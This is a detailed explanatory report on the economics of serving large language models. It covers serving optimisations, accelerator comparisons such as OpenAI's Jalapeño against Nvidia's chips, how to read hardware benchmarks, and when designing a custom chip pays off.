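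Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. By her figures, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it paid off only if its intended use lasted more than three years. Chip designers therefore focus on the operations existing commercial products need. She cites capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

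In a clear recent example from DeepSeek, Zhao and colleagues devised an 8-bit number format based on logarithms. It was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, but they didn't adopt it because converting the numbers on their GPUs could have added 50–100% to the overhead. The limit on experts is a weaker example, since DeepSeek dropped it in V4 after reorganising how the model's work is spread across chips.

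One reply to Hooker is that chip makers now also adapt their designs to models. Her essay names compression methods that the chips of 2020 did not support, and she expected chip makers to correct this. They have largely done so for low-precision numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips directly support formats in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. Zhao and colleagues had wanted this feature, and their paper lists further requests to chip makers. Some companies also design chips around their own models. DeepSeek adopted a 4-bit format for its experts before chips could take full advantage of it.

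This reply answers only part of Hooker's argument. All of these improvements help the transformer, the design behind today's large language models and the kind of established product she expected chip makers to serve. They don't show how a very different design would have done on chips built for it, and Hooker concedes that such comparisons are hard to make. The recent evidence supports a narrower claim, that hardware influences the choice between variants of the same basic design.

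A model that is cheap to run on one chip may be expensive on another. *GQLA* gives a single model two ways to compute attention, so a provider can use whichever suits its chips.

### Getting more from the same chips

Most improvements to the serving software leave the model's answers unchanged. Chunked prefill, for instance, overlaps the prefill and decode stages. In Epoch AI's example of Kimi K2.6 with 870 users, prefill takes about 0.87 seconds and decode about 1.3, so the two take about 2.2 seconds in sequence and about 1.3 when overlapped.

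Speculative decoding generates several tokens for each read of the weights and caches. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it would not have produced. The draft model takes little compute to run, and quality stays the same because the large model checks every token.

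Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding makes decode about three times as fast but increases total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill. In the Kimi example without overlap, decode would fall from 1.3 seconds to 0.43 while prefill stayed at 0.87. The total would fall from 2.2 seconds to 1.3, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If the provider already uses chunked prefill and has a full batch, the chips have no spare computing capacity for checking drafts. Speculative decoding then helps mainly by letting the provider run smaller batches, which give each user faster answers.

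DeepSeek-V3 has a small built-in module that drafts one extra token. Zhao and colleagues report that the model accepts this token 80–90% of the time, which makes each user's answer arrive 1.8 times as fast but slightly reduces total output. The technique can also conflict with latent attention, because checking two tokens in one pass doubles attention's operations per byte to about 484, more than an H100 can perform in the time it takes to read a byte from memory.

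Better low-level code lets a model use more of a chip's stated speed. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had cut serving costs by 20% by optimising the code that runs on its GPUs, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (程, 2026). OpenAI also improved its speculative decoding.

Reusing the KV cache lets a coding agent skip most of its prefill, because each request mostly repeats the previous one and adds a little text. HBM is too scarce to hold the cache while the user is away, so the provider moves it to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. At V3's 70 KB per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 7 GB. Zhao and colleagues warn that moving caches back to the GPU can saturate its connection to the rest of the server and delay the traffic between experts.

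V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much drive storage for its cache as V4-Flash. One reason is that DeepSeek no longer keeps the separate cache for the most recent tokens on the drives. When a user returns, the model rebuilds that cache approximately by rereading a short stretch of text. DeepSeek found that this causes a negligible loss of quality compared with reusing an exact copy.

Running prefill and decode on separate machines, as DeepSeek does, also keeps long prompts from delaying other users' answers. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) argues for splitting decode as well, by moving attention to chips that use only on-chip memory. These chips have far more memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic capacity, which suits attention because, unlike the expert layers, it doesn't benefit from larger batches.

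### Routing and thinking effort

A provider can also send easy questions to a smaller model, as ChatGPT's automatic setting does. If a router sent 80% of tokens to a model the size of V4-Flash and the rest to one the size of V4-Pro, the average arithmetic per token would fall to about 41% of what Pro alone needs. Heim told Scientific American that Anthropic had started to make Claude Sonnet, which is smaller and less capable than its flagship Opus, the default.

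When a router chooses which model answers each question, the quality of the answers depends on the router as well as the models, because a hard question that looks easy goes to the weaker model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router failed for part of the first day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said afterwards that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

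Lowering the default thinking effort makes the same model generate fewer tokens before it answers. This reduces every term of the formula, because the chips have fewer tokens to produce and a shorter cache to read for the later ones. Answer quality falls most on problems that need long reasoning.

### What the public gets

Because of these methods, the public often uses a smaller or less thorough version of the best model. DeepSeek's headline results for V4-Pro, for example, come from its maximum-effort mode, and the same weights may give worse answers at a lower setting. Sometimes the best model isn't on sale at all. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was more capable than Opus but larger and more expensive to run. Anthropic cited security as its reason for not releasing Mythos to the public, though some observers suspected a lack of capacity, according to *Anthropic is facing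 a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

Epoch AI expects that if demand outgrows supply, everyday users will move to smaller models, while the largest ones will be used for work that justifies their price, such as coding. If small models keep improving as quickly as DeepSeek's did, those users would get each new ability somewhat later, but would not necessarily lose any they already have.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, less thorough by default by lowering the effort setting from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay. A message in the program announced the change and users could switch back, but most kept the new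 default. After complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again on 7 April.

Two other changes made matters worse. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would cost less to resume. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. The repeated deletions also stopped Anthropic from reusing its cache, which the company believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

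On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Nolan reports that many users blamed a shortage of chips, since Anthropic had also had outages and tightened its limits at peak hours. Anthropic replied that it never intentionally degrades its models. Any provider has good reason to reduce delay and token use, whether or not it is short of chips, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from these changes alone.

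Someone who suspects a silent downgrade can start by running the same tasks through the app and the API. Anthropic's three changes did not affect the API, so worse results in the app alone would have suggested a problem with the app's settings. If both get worse at once, the model or the serving software is the more likely cause.

A drop in output tokens per task is another sign of a downgrade, as is a change in how the model works. An analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, found that Claude Code started reading less of a project before editing it between late February and early March. That shift began before Anthropic lowered the default setting on 4 March, so the lower default can't be the whole explanation. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped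 displaying the model's full reasoning. Shorter visible reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a downgrade.

Small losses in quality are very hard to detect from ordinary use. Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. A tester would need roughly 3,800 independent attempts before a change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a model's success rate from 70% to 67%, at the usual 5% significance level.

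## Choosing a chip to run it on

The cost formula describes a chip only by its arithmetic speed C and memory bandwidth B, but memory size also matters because it limits how many users' caches fit beside the weights. A designer can't maximise all three. The machines that print chips can expose about 858 square millimetres at a time, and area used for arithmetic units can't also hold memory. HBM sits outside the processor but connects along its edges, so the length of those edges limits the number of connections.

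Memory on the processor itself is called SRAM. It is extremely fast because data travels only a short distance, but it needs six transistors to store each bit, while HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor. Most accelerators therefore have at most a few hundred megabytes of SRAM, and hundreds of gigabytes of HBM.

The table gives the makers' figures for accelerators in use or arriving in late 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes the figures for Trainium3, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports those for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. Arithmetic speed is in thousands of trillions of 4-bit operations per second unless marked otherwise. The last column is memory divided by bandwidth, the time the chip needs to read its full memory once.

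| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Arithmetic | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300 racks) | 288 GB | 8 | 15 | 36 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 | 35 | 13 ms |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 19.6 | 40 | 22 ms |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 | 10 | 33 ms |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 | 2.5 | 29 ms |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 7 | 10 | 31 ms |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 288 GB | 9.2 | 12 | 31 ms |
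| OpenAI Jalapeño | 216 GB | 15.4 | 13.4 | 14 ms |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 | 1.2 (8-bit) | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.002 ms |

If a dense model's weights and caches fill the memory, no user can get tokens faster than the last column allows. That is about 28 tokens per second on a B300 and 76 on a Rubin. To go faster, a provider has to spread the model over more chips. The last two chips keep everything in SRAM and can read it thousands of times faster, but they hold far less for their size. (Cerebras' arithmetic figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.)

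The break-even batch b* = pC/(2B) shows which workloads suit each chip's mix of compute and memory bandwidth. For a dense model at 4 bits, it is about 400 users on a Rubin, 220 on a Jalapeño and 130 on a Trainium3. On a Groq 3 LPU, with 8-bit weights, it is four. A chip with a high b* has plenty of compute for prefill and large batches, but leaves most of it unused when it decodes for only a few users.

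### GPUs and the cloud companies' chips

A GPU contains thousands of small programmable processors with matrix-multiplication units attached. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia added hardware for AI in stages, starting with matrix units in 2017, followed by circuits that move blocks of data and then a dedicated memory for partial results. The programmable parts use chip area and power, but they let a GPU run almost any new model design soon after it appears. Nvidia and AMD also sell their GPUs to anyone, whereas most custom chips can only be rented from the cloud company that designed them.

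Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do most of their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per multiplier, and feeds the input numbers in from one side. Each multiplier multiplies each input by its weight, adds the result to a running sum from a neighbour, and passes on the input and the new sum. The chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory, and it needs little circuitry to schedule the work.

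The drawback is the grid's fixed size. On a grid 128 multipliers wide, a matrix with 130 columns takes two passes, and the second uses only two columns, so almost half the capacity of the two passes goes unused.

In April 2026, Google split its eighth TPU generation into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving. The 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as its predecessor, so it can keep more of the KV cache on the chip. Microsoft launched Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware then in its data centres. Meta first built its MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements, and later generations add the memory bandwidth that language models need. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, judged in August that neither the Microsoft nor the Meta programme had made a successful start.

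Trainium3 has the lowest arithmetic speed and bandwidth of the HBM chips in the table. Its eight cores process 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, so rounding a model to 4 bits saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic time. Yet when Chen and colleagues tested it by replaying real sessions of coding agents, it did more work per dollar at every speed per user than every other accelerator tested except Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though users waited rather long for the first token. This is partly because Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, and partly because Trainium3 reaches its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do.

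A chip can also be good for serving but awkward for research. Researchers keep changing the model's design and need software that supports every variation, while a serving team has to make one fixed design run well. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) write that Trainium used to fall short on research for this reason, although Anthropic was already serving Claude on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Amazon has since added support for PyTorch, the software most researchers use. Chen and Patel liked the new support but ran into a few bugs.

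Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, with ten times Trainium3's arithmetic speed, five times its bandwidth and twice its memory (智东西, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*, 2026). A single system will link up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips. Amazon still expects to need GPUs. At the company's conference in December 2026, the head of AWS said AWS would install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026).

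### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip developed with Broadcom, on 24 June 2026. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and the electronics maker Celestica builds the boards and racks. The announcement's summary gives the time "from design to production" as nine months, but in the full text, the nine months run from the initial design to tape-out, when the designers send the finished plans to the factory.

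Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a longer timeline. OpenAI started hiring the team in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, in November 2025. Most production will come at the end of 2027, more than three years after the project began. That is still quick for a first chip, and OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the design. OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems to be running in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

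Jalapeño has an ordinary amount of HBM but very high bandwidth for its 700-watt power rating. Its main novelty is how data reaches the processor cores. On a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through a shared system, which adds delay. Jalapeño has 64 slices, each pairing a group of cores with its own part of the HBM. Software places the weights and caches so that most reads stay within a slice, and a separate fast network combines the slices' results. The shorter delays help most with small batches, when there is little other work to do while waiting for data. A rack holds 128 chips, and up to 16 racks can work as one system of 2,048 chips.

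Many large providers run prefill and decode on separate chips. OpenAI runs both on the same chips, arguing that traffic changes through the day. Suppose a provider has 100 chips and reserves 50 for each stage. If prefill grows to 70% of the work, the 50 prefill chips can handle only 71% of requests, and more than half of the decode chips sit idle. Separate pools must also send each KV cache across the network. Shan and colleagues accept this reasoning but add that separation can still be the better choice where demand is large and predictable, and that Nvidia's and AMD's chips benefit greatly from it.

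OpenAI presented its first test results for Jalapeño on 25 August at Hot Chips, an engineering conference. The tests used three open-weight models: OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 with about 670 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The results come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), and Jalapeño's figure is first in each pair.

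| Model | Compared with | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Shortest time per request | Top speed per user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s | 1,459 vs 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s | 700 vs 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s | 694 vs 182 |

OpenAI announced 1.5 to 1.9 times higher throughput per kilowatt and 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency, but these gains apply in different settings. A provider gets peak throughput when serving many users at once and the lowest latency when serving very few, so no single user benefits from both in full.

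OpenAI supplied the numbers, but Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its laboratory. They also checked that the models answered the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as well as they did on Nvidia's chips. GSM8K is easy for current models, so it would reveal a broken implementation but perhaps not a small loss of quality.

The most important omission is Vera Rubin, which Nvidia had started shipping by then and which uses the same new type of HBM as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues added Vera Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin and about the same number per dollar. Both systems had immature software, and the results came from separate tests.

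In the main comparisons, neither side used speculative decoding, which any provider would use in practice. OpenAI also tested DeepSeek R1 with the technique switched on for the GB300 only. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that this shrank Jalapeño's lead from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency. Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller gain at full load, since the technique raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about a tenth. A three- to fivefold cut is more plausible when the chip is serving fast answers to few users.

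The tests also left out long conversations with many turns, which are typical of coding agents and put more strain on cache storage and scheduling. They did not include the largest open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. OpenAI writes that Jalapeño's lead was wider on OpenAI's own frontier models, but gives no figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* points out that OpenAI still needs other accelerators for training, because it built Jalapeño for serving.

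The evidence supports the claim that, on short requests, Jalapeño beats the Nvidia generation most providers were using in mid-2026. It provides little information about how Jalapeño will compare with what Nvidia sells in late 2027, when most of the Jalapeño chips arrive. OpenAI should also have a better version by then. The tested chips were an early revision, and the next one, already being made in August, should deliver about 25% more performance per watt.

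### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras designed their chips to use SRAM instead of HBM. Groq's first chip held 230 MB of SRAM, so even a small model had to be divided among dozens of chips. Its compiler plans what each chip does in every clock cycle, so no chip has to wait an unpredictable time for data from memory. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and now offers the Groq 3 LPU, with 500 MB per chip and 256 chips in a rack. Cerebras makes one chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip is about as wide as a dinner plate and has 44 GB of SRAM spread among some 900,000 cores.

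A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Two Rubin GPUs could hold it, but it would take 12 Cerebras wafers, about 1,000 Groq 3 LPUs (four racks) or over 2,000 of Groq's original chips.

Users' caches need space as well. Twelve wafers hold 528 GB, which leaves 28 GB after the weights. If the model stores 70 KB per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 0.56 GB, so about 50 fit. At 128,000 tokens, only three fit. A Vera Rubin rack with 20.7 TB of HBM has room for the weights and more than 2,000 conversations of that length.

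A model with 27 billion parameters takes 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a single wafer. If it needs as much cache per token as the trillion-parameter model, the remaining 30 GB can hold the cache for 54 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. The smaller model therefore serves about as many people on one wafer as the larger model does on twelve.

The comparison becomes more even if the provider buys more wafers, because the weights don't have to be stored again. With 24 wafers, the large model would have room for about 990 conversations, or 41 per wafer. So a very large model can run on such chips at a reasonable cost per user, but only if the provider buys dozens of wafers for each copy and has enough traffic to keep them busy. A small model can be economical on one machine, which is why very fast chips often serve smaller models.

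Two newer systems avoid the problem by combining both kinds of memory. Nvidia pairs its Groq racks with Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle prefill and attention, which need the large caches, and the Groq chips run the other layers during decode.

Amazon announced its own version, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Trainium3 chips do the prefill and a new SRAM chip does the decode. Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, an open-weight model it released the same day. Ergo generates about 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and a peak of 2,200 on the combined system, which is available only in a limited preview.

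*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 550 GB. If all of them have to be in SRAM, and Amazon's chip holds about as much as a Groq 3 LPU, one copy of the model needs around 1,100 chips. Amazon runs a large cloud, so it can hope to find enough customers to fill such a system. *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* (Dolejš) reports that the company also plans to adapt other companies' models to Trainium3SR.

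Chips with HBM are getting closer to the speed of Cerebras, which runs GPT-OSS 120B at about 3,000 tokens per second. Jalapeño reached 1,459 without speculative decoding.

### A chip for a single model

Taalas, a start-up based in Toronto, builds the weights into the chip's wiring. Its first product, the HC1, runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each weight is a fixed part of the circuit that does the multiplication, so the chip doesn't fetch weights from memory. SRAM holds only the KV cache and small adjustments to the model. In February 2026, Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, without HBM or liquid cooling.

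Taalas puts in a new model by changing two of the chip's many layers, which it says takes about two months. The provider still has to buy new hardware whenever it changes models. Small models improve so quickly that one wired into a chip could be outdated before the chip has paid for itself. The HC1 also stores some weights in only 3 bits each, which Taalas acknowledged reduces quality somewhat.

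At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would take 125 large chips, and switching to a newer model would mean replacing all of them at once. The approach makes more sense for a small model that does one fixed job for years, such as transcribing speech, than for a frontier model.

### Fast models that the public can use

The table lists some models customers can use on these chips. The Cerebras, Groq and Taalas entries are from the companies' lists in early 2026. Ergo's regular speed and price are from 钛媒体's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026). Prices are per million tokens, with the input price first.

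| Model | Parameters | Chip | Tokens per second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | Free demonstration |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Groq | 840 | $0.05 / $0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | Cerebras | 3,000 | $0.35 / $0.75 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | Groq | 500 | $0.15 / $0.60 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | Cerebras | 1,000 | $2.25 / $2.75 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | Trainium3 | 400 | $1 / $3 |
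| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | Trainium3SR | Up to 2,200 | Limited preview |

Faster service doesn't always cost much more. Cerebras charged about a quarter more than Groq for output from GPT-OSS 120B and delivered it six times as fast, although its input tokens cost over twice as much. Ergo's weights are public, so other companies can host it too. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers on 3 December, including Amazon. The cheapest charged $0.90 and $2.70, only a tenth less than Amazon, so customers pay little extra for the standard service on Trainium3.

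Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras hardware and writes code at more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI described it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it, and they could choose between it and the slower but more capable GPT-5.3-Codex.

Ergo makes that choice less stark, but doesn't remove it. In tests by Amazon (2026), Ergo solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a public software-engineering benchmark, slightly more than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it was well behind both on software tasks from Amazon's own business, which the company had kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65.4% on these, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The private tasks are the better evidence, because developers can't tune a model to them.

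### How to read a hardware benchmark

The same tests can support very different claims. The table compares Jalapeño with the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 using five ratios. The first is calculated from OpenAI's figures and the chips' power ratings, and OpenAI and ServeTheHome report the other four.

| What is compared | Jalapeño's advantage |
|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 0.83 times (the GB300 wins) |
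| Peak throughput per kilowatt | 1.7 times |
| The same, with speculative decoding on the GB300 only | 1.5 times |
| Shortest time per request | 3.6 times |
| Throughput per kilowatt at 169 tokens per second per user | 104 times |

The factor of 104 is correct but is a poor guide to a typical service. At 169 tokens per second, the GB300 is at its top speed and can serve very few users at once, while Jalapeño is far from its limit and can still run a large batch. A buyer should look at the whole curve of throughput against speed per user and find the point that matches the planned product. That may be 50 tokens per second for a chatbot and several times as much for a voice assistant or coding agent.

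Buyers should compare chips using the resource that limits them most. A company with a fixed supply of electricity should compare throughput per kilowatt, and one with limited money should compare cost per token. Throughput per chip matters least, because a "chip" can be anything from a 700-watt processor to a whole wafer. Nvidia's GB300 package contains two large processor dies and draws twice as much power as Jalapeño, so it should have higher throughput per package. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts its lead at 20–25%. OpenAI's figures imply a lead of 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5.

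Performance per kilowatt depends on which power is counted. OpenAI's figures use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño. The chip drew 550 watts or less in the tests, but a full system of 128 chips and their host computers draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems by all the power a site would need, and Jalapeño still led.

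SemiAnalysis bases its comparisons of cost per token on what a large buyer pays to own each system. The ranking may differ for a customer who rents, because the cloud company's margin may be higher on one chip than another.

The model and the number format matter too. Jalapeño is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, whereas a ratio of two is more usual. Its advantage in prefill could therefore disappear on a model that needs 8-bit arithmetic. A fair test uses the same model and format on both chips and checks that the answers are equally good. A buyer can learn little about a model ten times the size from a result for GPT-OSS 120B, which uses only about 5 billion parameters per token.

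Context length can also change how chips rank. Most published comparisons use a single turn with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A coding agent's speed depends largely on how well the system reuses caches from earlier turns, so a chip with fast arithmetic can lose its lead on coding work if its software is immature.

InferenceX, the public benchmark series from SemiAnalysis, covers most of these points. It plots throughput and cost across the range of speeds and repeats the tests as software improves. In 2026, it added AgentX, which replays coding-agent sessions. By November, it included Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and OpenAI chips. Chip makers help to tune their own entries, and the Jalapeño tests were run in OpenAI's laboratory. The results therefore show what experts can achieve, and an ordinary customer may get less. SemiAnalysis also sells market research to the industry.

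MLPerf Inference, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has stricter rules, but its results come out only about twice a year. In its main division, every company runs the same models and must stay within a set margin of the original model's accuracy, usually 1%. Other participants can inspect the code before the results are published. The offline test measures only total throughput, while the server tests also require a minimum speed. For Llama 2 70B, the standard server test allows up to 200 milliseconds per token, or five tokens per second, and the interactive version allows 40 milliseconds. A system that leads the standard test may do badly in the interactive one.

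MLPerf results don't include prices, and companies choose which tests to enter. If a maker enters its chip only in the standard test, a buyer who needs fast answers should ask the maker for the interactive result.

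## Deciding whether to design a custom chip

A company that serves a frontier model can get its accelerators in three ways. It can buy or rent GPUs made by Nvidia or AMD. It can rent a custom chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, from the cloud company that designed it. Or it can commission its own chip, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño. The first two options give the company a tested product and let it change supplier later, but the price includes the supplier's profit. Commissioning a chip avoids part of that profit, but the company has to pay for the design before it knows how well the chip will perform.

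A company that designs a custom chip usually still buys it from another company. For the TPU, according to Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which adds its own margin.

### The break-even rule

The design costs the same however many chips the company makes. If the design costs F and each chip saves s compared with the best alternative, the company recovers its money after

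N = F/s

chips. As an illustration, a design that costs $1 billion and saves $5,000 per chip pays for itself after 200,000 chips.

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources cited in Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 75%, so the price would be 6,400/(1 − 0.75), or $25,600. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably about 60%, which would put the price of the same chip at $16,000. The saving of $9,600 per chip would cover the design cost after about 52,000 chips.

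Multiplying by Jalapeño's 1.25 kilowatts per chip converts the number of chips into electrical power.

| Design cost | Saving per chip | Chips needed | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $9,600 | 52,000 | 65 MW |
| $0.5 billion | $5,000 | 100,000 | 125 MW |
| $1 billion | $9,600 | 104,000 | 130 MW |
| $1 billion | $5,000 | 200,000 | 250 MW |

Cooling and other overheads would raise the last figure to 300–375 megawatts. Anthropic's 2025 deal with Google suggests a similar ratio of power to chips. It covered up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic plans to secure up to one million Google TPUs by 2026*.

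The largest companies pass these thresholds easily. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 200,000 in a little over three weeks. Amazon had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026. OpenAI's case is closer. Shan and colleagues report that its next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, enough for at most 80,000 chips. That many chips would recover half a billion dollars at $9,600 per chip, but not at $5,000.

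A company that uses 10 megawatts can power about 8,000 chips. To recover half a billion dollars spent on a custom chip, it would have to save $62,500 on each one, which is more than a GB200 costs by Epoch AI's estimate ($33,000–42,000 per GPU). A company of that size should buy or rent chips rather than design its own.

The calculation covers one design, but a chip stays competitive for only a few years. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reports that Meta plans to deploy four new generations of its own chips by the end of 2027. Later designs can reuse earlier work, but each has to recover its own costs before the next replaces it.

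### What goes into the saving

The example assumed that the custom chip does as much work as the GPU. In general,

s = rP − c

where P is the price of the GPU, c the price of the custom chip, and r the work the custom chip does as a share of the GPU's. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while Nvidia's H100 sells for over $20,000. On paper, Trainium2 has about 66% of the H100's arithmetic speed. If that were the right measure of work, Amazon would save at least 0.66 × $20,000 − $4,000, or about $9,200 per chip. Amazon pays so little partly because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

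Other companies can try to do without Broadcom as well. In the B200 example, managing manufacturing and testing in-house would save up to another $9,600 per chip. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) estimates that a team to do this would cost perhaps $100 million a year or more. At $100 million, and with the full $9,600 saving, the company would need about 10,400 chips a year to cover the cost of the team. It would also bear the risk of manufacturing problems itself.

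Small differences in utilisation have a large effect on s. Suppose the custom chip has the same specifications as the B200 but does only three quarters as much work. The saving falls from $9,600 to $3,200, and the number of chips needed to break even triples. If the chip does less than 62.5% as much work as the B200, there is no saving. A chip built only for serving, like Jalapeño, is at a disadvantage because the company can't switch it to training when requests fall.

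The other main influence on r is software. Nvidia's customers can use code that engineers have been improving for years, whereas OpenAI started from nothing. Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI tunes each of the chip's low-level routines individually, and some run to about 3,000 lines. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, now does much of this work. When OpenAI wanted to test DeepSeek's models on Jalapeño, it had no code for latent attention, and Codex wrote it without help from the engineers who specialise in such routines. In less than two weeks, throughput more than doubled at some settings. If coding agents keep making this easier, Nvidia's software will be less of a reason to buy its chips. But OpenAI's published tests left out long, many-turn sessions, which are harder for the software to handle.

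Renting a custom chip also requires new software. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its models for TPUs, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026).

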